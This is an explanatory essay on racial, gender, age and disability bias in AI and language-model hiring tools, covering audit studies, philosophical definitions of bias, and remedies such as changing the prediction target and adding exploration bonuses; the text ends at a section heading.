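Gaebler and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. When only the top rating counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When the second-highest rating also counted, white applicants passed more often. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and the differences could have come from the model or from the applicants' qualifications.

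The researchers therefore ran an audit study on the model. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received moderately higher ratings than white ones.

Other researchers have since used different tasks:

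- An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open models whether to interview applicants, and added details about real employers to the instruction.
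- Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man's CV and a woman's in 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again.
- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models for a yes or no on each applicant in 24,024 pairs with Black and white names. They compared men and women in 13 of the models.
- Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented profiles for 177 occupations. The profiles stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status outright.

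| Experiment | Women compared with men | Black applicants compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Moderately higher ratings | Moderately higher ratings from most models |
| An and colleagues | 0.45 points higher out of 100 | Black men 0.30 points lower than white men; Black women 0.16 points higher than white women |
| Karvonen and Marks | More interviews, but usually a smaller effect than for race | Up to 12 percentage points more interviews |
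| Rozado | Chosen in 56.9% of pairs | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | From 1.9 points fewer callbacks to 5.8 points more | From 2.1 points fewer callbacks to 3.0 points more |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler, post-trained models | Selected 13% more often | Selected 8% more often |

The tilt towards women is fairly consistent. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, ten of the 13 models significantly favoured women, two showed no clear gap, and only GPT-3.5 favoured men. Results on race are more mixed. Nine of their 14 models favoured Black applicants, four showed no clear gap, and GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants. But VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by An and colleagues, reports that most of the five models tested scored Black men lower than white men. In Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), most of 20 models showed no significant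 difference by ethnicity when choosing people for promotions, loans and other benefits.

Other groups do worse. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-trained models selected disabled applicants 6% less often than others with the same qualifications. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that post-training made models 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45.

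The newest model Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini, released the month before, showed no clear gap by race or sex, but an employer can't assume the same of its own model.

### Why the results disagree

GPT-3.5 favoured different groups in different tasks. It favoured women and minorities when rating teachers, women but not Black men when scoring entry-level résumés, and men and white applicants when answering yes or no. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the tasks also differed. In the yes-or-no task, GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so the gap depended on who fell into the bottom tenth. With the pass mark of 80 that An and colleagues considered, about 35% of applicants would pass. These cutoffs could produce different gaps because a model can favour one group near the bottom of the scale and another near the top.

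GPT-3.5 already favoured women in other experiments. It was the only model from 2023 that Gao and colleagues tested, so this weakens their suggestion that changes in post-training between 2023 and 2024 reversed the bias.

The direction of the gap can also depend on what the employer asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But one of the five, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback experiment by Gao and colleagues. A salary estimate may partly reflect what men and women typically earn, which is a different question from who should get an interview.

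The female versions used words such as "empathetic" and the male versions used words such as "decisive", so the salary gap didn't come only from names and pronouns. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the instruction described an ordinary recruiter, and in one when it described a senior expert.

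Comparing applicants side by side can also make a slight preference matter more. When the models Rozado tested scored each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible. In direct comparisons, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, as would happen if a woman's name decided about one pair in seven and the other pairs split evenly. The CVs were closely matched, so a small preference could often decide the choice.

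The order in which applicants were listed mattered more than their sex. The applicant listed first was chosen 63.5% of the time, and *Fragile preferences* also reports much stronger effects for order than for gender. If a tool lists applicants in the order they applied and group B tends to apply later, the tool could select B less often even if the model ignores group membership.

Karvonen and Marks show that a model's bias can depend heavily on its instructions. With a simple instruction that warned against bias, their models showed almost none. Adding a description of Meta from its careers pages raised the gap in favour of Black applicants from 2 to 11 percentage points in one open model, Mistral Small. Three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no directly. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought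 the gaps back.

The gap remained about the same size after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was responsible. The gap also ran in the same direction for other companies. So the added details probably brought out a tendency that the models already had.

Some gaps may come from a model's general sensitivity to small changes in a résumé. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that retrieve résumés for a job could react as strongly to edits unrelated to any group as to changes of race or gender. An employer should also replace some names with others from the same group. If this changes as many decisions as switching groups does, and switching groups doesn't consistently favour either one, the tool is unstable rather than biased against one of them.

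An unstable tool can still treat people badly. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries written by language models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording sometimes changed. In a simulated hiring process, these changes in wording made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so a check of average selection rates could miss the problem.

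### Before and after post-training

To find out whether post-training causes a bias, researchers can give the same applications to a base model and to its post-trained version. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this for ten pairs of models. The table shows the selection rates implied by the changes they report, beside results from earlier experiments on human employers:

| Comparison | Human employers | Models before post-training | Models after post-training |
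|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 4% more often | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black applicants with white | 32% less often | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled applicants with others | 41% less often | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Post-training clearly changed how the models behaved, but the table may exaggerate how much preference it added, because the base models barely responded to qualifications either. If a base model answered at random four times out of five and otherwise behaved like the finished model, a 13% advantage for women would appear as about 3%, even though post-training had added no preference.

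We can partly check this by comparing how much each effect grew. Post-training increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, the advantage for women by 396%, and the advantage for Black applicants by 413%. If less randomness were the whole explanation, all of these should have grown by about the same proportion. Post-training therefore probably added some preference for women and Black applicants, but most of the increase could come from models answering less randomly. The disability penalty grew by only 152%, so it became smaller relative to the weight of qualifications.

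Olmo 3's developers also release intermediate versions of the model, which let Bone and colleagues trace its increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. The same stage most improved the model's selection of applicants by skills and experience. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, may therefore be right to suspect post-training, but people's preferences between answers aren't necessarily the cause.

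*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also tested Olmo 3 by checking which sex it assigned to a worker. The odds that it assigned female were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards checkable answers. Most of the shift happened during supervised fine-tuning.

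Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a cause in Olmo 3's safety-training examples. Examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This may explain why disabled applicants didn't gain the same advantage, but the evidence is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with more examples about disability.

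### Whether the models mirror employers

People often say that AI hiring tools merely mirror past hiring decisions or the labour market. That is a reasonable description of a tool that learned from biased callbacks, but general models don't fit it well. Most of the post-trained models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested favour Black applicants, whereas human employers have tended to favour white ones. (The 32% figure for human employers is much larger than the difference of about 8% that Kline and colleagues found, but the direction is the same.)

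Some patterns do resemble the labour market. The models Rozado tested favoured women in every profession, though not significantly for carpenters, and favoured them more in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48). In Olmo 3, the base model's stereotypes about occupations persisted even as later training made it more likely to assume that any worker was a woman. The model seems to have learned which jobs to associate with women in pre-training, then shifted its answers towards women across occupations in post-training. The penalty for older applicants also matches findings from audits of human employers.

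Another pattern resembles statistical discrimination by human employers. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-trained models gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit for the same general skills, but penalized them more for missing work experience. Because the applicants were invented, the experiment can't show whether the models' assumptions about these groups are accurate.

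A language model's bias is therefore poor evidence about the employer using it. The tool may penalize older applicants even if the company's recruiters never did.

### With and without signs of the group

An employer can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change the information it gives the model. Rozado replaced names with neutral labels, alternated which sex got which label, and found that the models chose men and women equally often. This confirms that the names caused the gap, but the equal rates were inevitable because the CVs contained no other signs of gender.

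Real applications contain many other signs of race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple model could still predict race and gender quite accurately. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Race was probably part of the reason, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the models' internal signals for race, which they had identified using unrelated examples. The colleges themselves may also have affected the results.

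Swapping names is usually more informative than deleting them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models score any résumé lower when it includes a name, while others score it higher. Deleting names can therefore change scores for reasons unrelated to group membership.

Suppose the company submits every application twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and the tool passes the following shares:

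| | With A names | With B names |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's applications | 40% | 42% |
| Group B's applications | 30% | 32% |

With their real names, 40% of A and 32% of B pass, a gap of eight points. But a B name raises an applicant's chances by two points. If everyone had the same kind of name, the gap would be ten points, all from the rest of the application. Those ten points could reflect real differences in qualifications, or features such as foreign degrees that the model undervalues. The company can't tell which from the name swap, so it would still need evidence about how well such applicants do the job.

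Asking the model to explain its decisions is unlikely to help find the source. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Before and after training on an employer's decisions

Researchers have compared models before and after post-training, and with and without signs of an applicant's group. No published experiment seems to test a general language model before and after training on one employer's decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes close by comparing general models with one built for hiring. But those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an employer's labels.

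A vendor could run the missing test in three steps:

1. Give matched résumés to the general model and measure the gap.
2. Train a copy on the employer's past decisions and give it the same résumés.
3. Train a second copy on the same applications, but with new verdicts from reviewers who couldn't see the names.

Suppose women's pass rate is three points higher than men's in the general model, two points lower in the first copy, and three points higher again in the second. The recruiters' decisions have then moved the tool five points towards men, although its final gap is only two points. If both copies favour men by two points, the recruiters' reaction to names probably didn't cause the shift. The reviewers may share the recruiters' other prejudices, or the model may be using gender in place of qualifications missing from its inputs.

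If the recruiters' decisions had moved the tool only three points, the two biases would have canceled out and the finished version would have shown no gap. A gap could then appear when the vendor switched to a new general model, even if the employer's records and recruiters stayed the same.

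## Decide whether to call the result biased

An employer may find the source of a gap and still face an argument about whether to call its tool "biased". Suppose the employer has shown that its records come from world 1, where recruiters marked down 80 of group B's 400 qualified applicants and the tool learned to do the same. The vendor may say the tool isn't biased, because it reproduces its training data accurately. The rejected applicants will say it obviously is, even if they agree with the vendor on every fact.

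*Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems* (Danks and London, 2017) suggests starting from an older, neutral sense of bias as "deviation from a standard". The same thing can then be biased by one standard and not by another. Its example is aerospace engineering, where women made up 7.8% of the workforce. That is a statistical bias relative to the population, but whether it is also a moral bias depends on why there were so few women and what a fair distribution of jobs would be. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) adds that the deviation must be systematic, so a tool that makes scattered mistakes about everyone isn't biased.

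Anyone who calls a tool biased therefore has to name the standard it deviates from. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) points out that computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists often use the word differently, which makes this easy to forget. The tool in world 1 matches the recruiters' verdicts but deviates from true quality. Once the vendor and the applicants both acknowledge this, they only have to argue about which standard matters.

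### Whether a faithful copy of biased records is biased

The vendor has a good argument. Retraining the same program on accurate labels would eliminate the gap in world 1, so the cause must lie in the records and the people who made them. Blaming the records also directs the employer's attention to its recruiters, who would keep misjudging people if the company only scrapped the software. Some people go further and say that no algorithm can be biased, because algorithms are only mathematics.

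Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, traces part of this dispute to the word "algorithm". If the word means pure mathematics, such as addition, it makes no sense to call an algorithm biased. If it means a whole hiring system, including its data and users, it clearly can be biased. Stinson prefers a middle sense, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased even when the data are correct.

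In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The boards had everyone's name right, but they harmed these children by using alphabetical order to allocate scarce teachers. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. A hiring tool that listed tied applicants alphabetically and passed the first 50 would have the same fault.

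Whether to call a result biased depends as much on the task as on the rule that produced it. Stinson supervised a university exam where students were assigned to halls by surname. Almost everyone in the last hall was Asian, but that hall was as good as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged.

Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers optimize an algorithm to succeed by some measure, and so build in the view that this measure is the important one. This is their answer to people who compare an algorithm to a hammer, which isn't biased even if someone uses it in a biased way. In world 1, somebody chose agreement with the recruiters as the measure, and a different choice would have produced a different tool.

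It is also unclear what being faithful to the data requires. The screener that used a certificate and a club had scores that were faithful to the recruiters' records, since it gave each group's certificate holders a score equal to the share of them recorded as "good". But all 400 interview places went to group A, although the recruiters had passed 320 people from group B, so the selections did not reflect the records. Even by the vendor's own standard, then, adding a cutoff can make a tool with faithful scores biased.

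The vendor is right that the recruiters caused the problem in world 1. But Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, and this bias is in the finished tool, which penalizes signs of group B. So the tool can be biased even though the recruiters are to blame. The vendor may share the blame if it should have asked what the labels recorded and didn't.

People discussing these questions often cite a Twitter exchange from June 2020, which was recorded in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. A program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and explained that the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that bias in a dataset doesn't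 account for all the harms of such systems. LeCun then said he hadn't meant that data was the only cause and listed others, including a model's training objective and how people deploy it.

That exchange was about who appeared in a collection of photographs, so it is a poor guide to biased hiring decisions. The program would probably have improved with more dark-skinned faces, but adding more verdicts by the same recruiters would not correct the archive in world 1.

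### Judging a tool by its purpose

The rejected applicants can argue that the company wanted a tool to find people who would be good at selling. If so, the right standard is true quality, and the recruiters' verdicts were only a means of estimating it. Danks and London make a similar argument about a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. The car may show no bias by the standard of Pittsburgh traffic, but it will have learned local customs, so it is biased if its makers intend it for the whole United States. Similarly, the screener in world 1 predicts the recruiters' decisions without bias, but its predictions of who would do the job well are biased.

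Whether the result is biased therefore depends on the tool's purpose, which somebody has to define. Franglen wanted his program at St George's to imitate the selection panel, and by that standard it did well. An employer would have a weak excuse if it said that it, too, only wanted to imitate its recruiters, because it values their verdicts as a guide to who will do the job well. If it uses the tool to decide who gets an interview, it is responsible for how well the tool chooses.

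A more serious problem is that employers can honestly disagree about what good work is. Fazelpour and Danks discuss a university that wants to predict "student success". If it measures success by first-year grades, its tool may disadvantage minority students who face extra difficulties when they arrive, but second-year grades might not.

Similarly, suppose group B's salespeople start with fewer contacts, so 32% of them meet their target in the first year and 40% in the second, while 40% of group A's salespeople meet it each year. A tool trained on first-year sales is then unbiased for a company that needs sales quickly but biased for one that hires people for the long term, even though the sales figures are correct in both cases. Fazelpour and Danks think such differences in goals matter more for algorithms than for politics, because people with different values can often support the same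 policy, whereas giving even slightly different weights to two goals will almost always produce a different model.

Judging a hiring tool by its purpose also takes more work than comparing it with its training data, because a claim of bias remains a hypothesis until someone tests it against evidence from outside that data.

### Two assumptions that stand in for evidence

People who have not run such tests often rely on an assumption instead. Friedler and colleagues named the two most common ones. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records show true quality with little error. In the running example, this means that recruiters did not wrongly mark down anyone in group B. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have the same true quality, whatever the records show, which would mean that 40% of group B are qualified.

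Each assumption justifies a different policy. If the records show true quality, an employer that gives similar scores to people with similar records also gives similar scores to people of similar quality. Friedler and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions, because any cutoff can separate two people who are nearly identical. If the groups are equal, the employer can instead require equal selection rates.

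A wrong assumption does harm in either world. Suppose the company has 720 places. If it insists on equal rates in world 2, it will pass 360 people from each group, turning away 40 qualified people from group A and taking 40 from group B who can't do the job. Friedler and colleagues regard this as discrimination against the group that performs better. If the company trusts the records in world 1, it turns away 80 qualified people from group B.

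Yeom and Tschantz combine these ideas in a definition. They accept a gap in a tool's selections only to the extent that the groups differ in true quality, and call anything more "disparity amplification":

gap in selection rates > gap in true quality

If the groups are equal, a tool can avoid this only by selecting them at equal rates. Yeom and Tschantz recommend a test called equalized odds for cases where the records are correct. The tool must select qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people.

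They doubt that either assumption is often true in practice and propose a range of intermediate ones that depend on how biased the records are. If 36% of group B are qualified, for example, the real gap is four points, which justifies only half of an eight-point gap in selections. A tool can therefore be more or less biased, which neither simple assumption accounts for.

Under this definition, a result can also be biased when the scores are accurate. In world 2, the same screener's scores are correct, but giving all 400 places to group A creates a 40-point gap when the real gap is eight points.

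Friedler and colleagues mention another meaning of "we're all equal". Someone may accept that the groups differ today but want the employer to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They treat the two versions as one assumption because the mathematics is the same. But an employer needs to know which version is meant, because a reliable skills test could disprove the claim that the groups are equal but not the claim that the company should treat them as equal.

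### When the labels are correct but the difference is unjust

In world 3, only 320 of group B's 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the recruiters judged all 1,000 correctly. But another 80 would have been qualified if group B's schools had received the same funding as group A's. Some people would call the company's tool biased in this world too, even though it makes no mistakes.

The legal scholar Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, offers the most developed argument for objecting to the tool. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as managers' biased reviews, from injustice that the data record accurately. In one example, Aliyah went to a poor school because resources were unjustly distributed, and now lacks skills that many employers want. An employer who turns her down for this reason "compounds" the injustice, because it bases its decision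 on a direct effect of the injustice and makes the harm worse. The employer chose which skills to ask for and how much weight to give them, even though it didn't create the bad school.

Hellman's principle against compounding injustice is about how employers should act, not a definition of bias. It gives them a moral reason against a decision that would compound an injustice, but their need for skilled workers may outweigh that reason. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only applicants who are slightly less skilled than their competitors. The employer doesn't need proof that injustice caused an applicant's lack of skill, but the reason is stronger when injustice is more likely to be the cause.

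Acting on the principle can also be costly. Hellman also gives the example of a life insurer that charges victims of domestic abuse more because they are more likely to die. If one insurer stopped doing this and spread the cost over its other customers, it might lose them to competitors, so Hellman suggests a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

Hertweck and colleagues examine a stricter rule, which requires equal selection rates if and only if the groups were born with equal potential and either biased measurement or injustice caused the gap. The argument for it is that applicants aren't responsible for a recruiter's prejudice or for the school they attended. If it is unfair for the prejudice to affect their chances, it seems equally unfair for the school to affect them.

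But Hertweck and colleagues reject this as a general rule and give two counterexamples. In one, discrimination has led a group to live in poor neighbourhoods, where pollution makes its children more likely to have a severe disorder. A perfectly accurate test selects unborn children for a treatment that prevents the disorder but causes migraines. The test selects children from this group at a higher rate, but nobody has reason to complain, because everyone who needs the treatment gets it and nobody else gets the migraines. Making the rates equal would only hurt people, either by withholding the treatment from some children who need it or by giving migraines to some who don't.

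The other counterexample concerns rescue drones after a flood. Sending them to the crowded city saves the most lives but leaves people in the suburbs with perhaps a tenth of the chance of rescue. If one group lives mostly in the suburbs, Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires moving towards equal rescue rates, even if no injustice led the group to live there.

The medical example applies less well to hiring, because healthy people don't want the treatment, while most applicants want the job. Aliyah has a reason to prefer a different decision even if the employer judged her skills correctly. The rule could still be right for hiring, but what people gain or lose from the decision matters as well as the history of the gap.

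Eidelson (2021), another legal scholar, agrees in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that accurate selection can be wrong, but objects to its future effects. If jobs go mainly to one race, employers learn to treat race as a sign of skill. Members of the other race then expect rejection and have less reason to train, so the difference in skill persists. This would be just as harmful if the original difference had arisen innocently. Eidelson also notes that predictions tend to make the pattern worse. Members of a disadvantaged group who would do very well often have less in common with other high performers, so a tool is more likely to overlook them.

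Eidelson does not call this bias "in the most familiar sense", because the objection would apply even if an employer knew who would perform best and hired exactly those people. Compounding injustice also may not be a separate wrong. Eidelson thinks Hellman's examples draw some of their appeal from a simpler idea, that we shouldn't make life harder for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* makes a similar criticism, and adds that using algorithms rarely violates some versions of Hellman's principle.

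### Whether calling a tool biased imposes a moral view on others

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, object to how people use the word "biased". They argue that when a regulator, a campaigner or someone writing official guidelines calls an algorithm biased, that person is demanding that someone fix it, restrict its use or compensate its victims. In their view, people who have power over others, or are trying to exert it, should make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their own will, like someone who demands that others keep the Sabbath.

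In one of their examples, which closely resembles world 3, a bank lends less often to an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may call the bank's algorithm biased, while someone who thinks justice only requires everyone to have enough may disagree.

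People can also disagree about whether everyone who adds to an injustice acts wrongly. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Taylor Swift benefits from several kinds of prejudice, and that selling her albums increases the resulting inequality, but it is hard to believe that she shouldn't sell them. They would allow a public charge of bias only if an algorithm meets three conditions:

1. It is less accurate for one group than for others.
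2. Using it leads to a result that is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of justice.
3. Nobody can reasonably deny that the injustice came about because its users failed in their own responsibilities.

Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of software that detects a serious eye disease. Trained human graders catch 90% of cases. If the software catches 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else, they would not call it biased, because both groups get better care than before. If it catches only 89% in the first group, doctors who use it for everyone give that group less than the accepted standard of care, so calling the software biased is justified.

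They also consider a tool clearly biased if it screens out Black job applicants but not white ones with similar qualifications and experience. World 1 is similar, because the tool rejects people who are as well qualified as those it accepts. The restriction doesn't cover a company that decides its own algorithm is too biased to use, so it needn't affect an employer's internal investigation.

The main problem with this proposal is that it isn't neutral. When reasonable people disagree, it adopts the least demanding moral view, so the gap stays, to the disadvantage of the rejected applicants. Muralidharan and colleagues know that many readers will find this implausible. They reply that reasonable disagreement is rarer than it seems, because it requires both sides to reason flawlessly from equally good evidence. But that requirement makes the test hard to apply, since people in a dispute seldom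 agree about whose reasoning is flawless.

In hiring, the disagreement is also often about facts. Until someone tests the records, two careful people with the same evidence may disagree about whether they are in world 1 or world 2. A regulator that followed the proposal strictly might have to avoid the word "biased" while a tool was rejecting qualified people, though it could still demand the evidence that would settle the question.

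### The verdicts in three worlds

To compare the standards, suppose the tool passes exactly the people recruiters would have recorded as "good", 400 from group A and 320 from group B. Suppose also that no injustice caused the difference in world 2.

| Standard | World 1: recruiters wrongly rejected 80 people | World 2: real difference, innocent cause | World 3: real difference, unequal schooling |
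|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the records | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| Equal selection rates | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Finding good workers | Biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| Equal rates if biased measurement or injustice caused the gap | Biased | Not biased | Biased |
| Hellman's principle | A reason against using the tool, if the recruiters' errors were unjust | No such reason | A reason against using the tool, which others may outweigh |
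| Eidelson's view | Biased, and may entrench inequality | Not biased, but may entrench inequality | Not biased, but may entrench inequality |
| Public justification | Regulators may call it biased | They may not | They may not |

An employer can fill in the first two rows from its archive alone, so each has the same answer in all three worlds. To fill in the other rows, the employer would need to know which world it is in.

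Performance data can distinguish world 1 from the other two, but not world 2 from world 3, because the 80 people would do the job badly in both. The employer would need evidence about their schooling, which it could get by comparing members of the two groups who went to equally well-funded schools. If the same share of these people is qualified in each group, schooling probably explains the gap, although families who get their children into better schools may differ in other ways. The employer can't determine whether the difference in funding was unjust by comparing applicants, because that is a moral question.

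It seems clearest to call the tool biased only in world 1, and to say that in world 3 it is accurate but may still be wrong to use. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly separates the fairness of a procedure from the question of how society should distribute its goods. The company's reasons for changing the tool also differ between the two worlds. In world 1 it misjudges applicants and loses good salespeople, so it has a reason to change the tool even if it cares only about profit. In world 3 changing the tool might mean accepting less skilled applicants or paying to train them, so the company needs a moral or legal reason to do it.

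The drawback is that many people will take "not biased" to mean nothing is wrong. The employer can prevent this by stating its finding in full. It might report that the tool rejects one in five of group B's qualified applicants, or that it judges both groups correctly but group B's applicants went to worse schools.

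## Choose a repair that fits the cause

An employer that knows why its tool scores one group lower still has to decide what to change. Suppose the tool passes exactly the people its recruiters would have recorded as "good", 400 from group A and 320 from group B. Someone proposes equal selection rates, which would mean passing another 80 people from B:

| | World 1: recruiters wrongly rejected 80 people | World 2: real difference |
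|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool alone | 80 qualified people from B miss out | No mistakes |
| Pass 80 more people from B | No mistakes, if the tool finds the right 80 | 80 people pass who can't do the job |

Even in world 1, equalizing rates works only if the tool can still distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones within group B. If it picked the extra 80 at random from the 680 people in B it had rejected, only about nine of the 80 would be qualified.

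Other causes call for other repairs:

| Source of the gap | Repair that fits | Repair that wastes effort or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Predict something else, or get new verdicts | Adding more verdicts by the same recruiters |
| Too few records of one group | Interview more people of the kind the records lack | Deleting names |
| A missing feature | Add the missing information | Forcing the tool to ignore gender |
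| A general language model's own tilt | Change the model or its instructions | Retraining the recruiters |
| A real difference | Train applicants or recruit more widely | Equal selection rates, if the aim is to find people who can already do the job |

In rough order of preference, an employer with biased labels can change the target, collect new labels, correct the old labels, restrict the inputs or constrain the outputs. The first two bring in new information about applicants. The other three rework existing records, which are equally consistent with biased labels and real differences, so they depend on an assumption about where the bias lies.

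### Change the target

The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) concludes that measurement errors in hiring data matter most in the target, which is what a model learns to predict. Changing the target can therefore remove a bias at its source.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses the best-known example, which comes from health care. Hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted how much each patient would cost. White patients tended to cost more than equally sick Black patients because they had better access to treatment, so the hospitals chose too few Black patients. The researchers who discovered this found that predicting a more direct measure of need made the choices fairer and more accurate.

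An employer can similarly predict who does well in an interview instead of who gets one. *Hiring as Exploration* compared these two targets at a Fortune 500 company, using only applicants the company had interviewed. When the two models disagreed, the company had hired 17–19% of the applicants favoured by the model trained on hires and 5–7% of those favoured by the model trained on recruiters' interview decisions.

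But a better target doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The model trained on hires would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed by more than half. Its target was also still a company decision. The researchers could not train a model on job performance, because only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

An employer with the same problem can collect good labels for a small group of applicants. It might give 300 applicants a work-sample test, including some it would normally reject, and have graders mark the results without seeing names. That is too few to train most models, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that such labels can still help a builder choose which inputs to use.

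### Collect new labels where the records are thin

A conventional hiring model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. If the company has interviewed few people with foreign degrees, the model's prediction for them is little better than a guess. When that guess is low, the company does not interview them and so does not collect the evidence that could correct it.

*Hiring as Exploration* tests a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

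score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual among past interviewees. The multiplier of 1.96 puts the score at the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks people by how good they could plausibly be. For a single yes-or-no feature, the uncertainty simplifies to √((1 − p) / (np)), where n is the number of past interviewees and p is the share who had the feature.

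Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people, 40 of them with foreign degrees. The model predicts that it would hire 10% of applicants with foreign degrees and 25% of the others. The table shows the scores in percentage points, first with these records and then after 160 more interviews with foreign graduates:

| Records | Foreign degree | Domestic degree | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 foreign graduates interviewed | 10 + 30 = 40 | 25 + 1 = 26 | Foreign |
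| 200 interviewed, 10% hired | 10 + 13 = 23 | 25 + 3 = 28 | Domestic |
| 200 interviewed, 30% hired | 30 + 13 = 43 | 25 + 3 = 28 | Foreign |

The bonus gets foreign graduates their first interviews. After that, their place depends increasingly on how well they do.

The researchers ran both models on about 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model had to fill the same number of interview places as the recruiters had:

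| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, but they made up nearly twice that share of the picks from the model with the bonus, even though it had no instruction to increase diversity. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the share of picks fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated quality of the picks declined slightly.

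This was a simulation on old records, so nobody interviewed the extra people. The researchers used similar applicants whom the company did interview to estimate how the extra people would have done. The model could also learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had picked, so it learned about unfamiliar applicants more slowly than it would have in real use. That kept those applicants' bonuses high and may have exaggerated the gain in diversity.

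That gain may not last. In further simulations, the researchers made one group's applicants steadily better or worse. The model with the bonus detected an improvement sooner than the conventional model did, but when a minority group's applicants became weaker, it selected far fewer of them.

If interviewers wrongly fail good applicants from group B, new interviews will also give the model more biased labels and make it more confident in them. The bonus is therefore a good repair for a company that has rarely given a group a chance, provided that the company judges the newcomers by blind tests or by counting their output.

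### Correct the old labels

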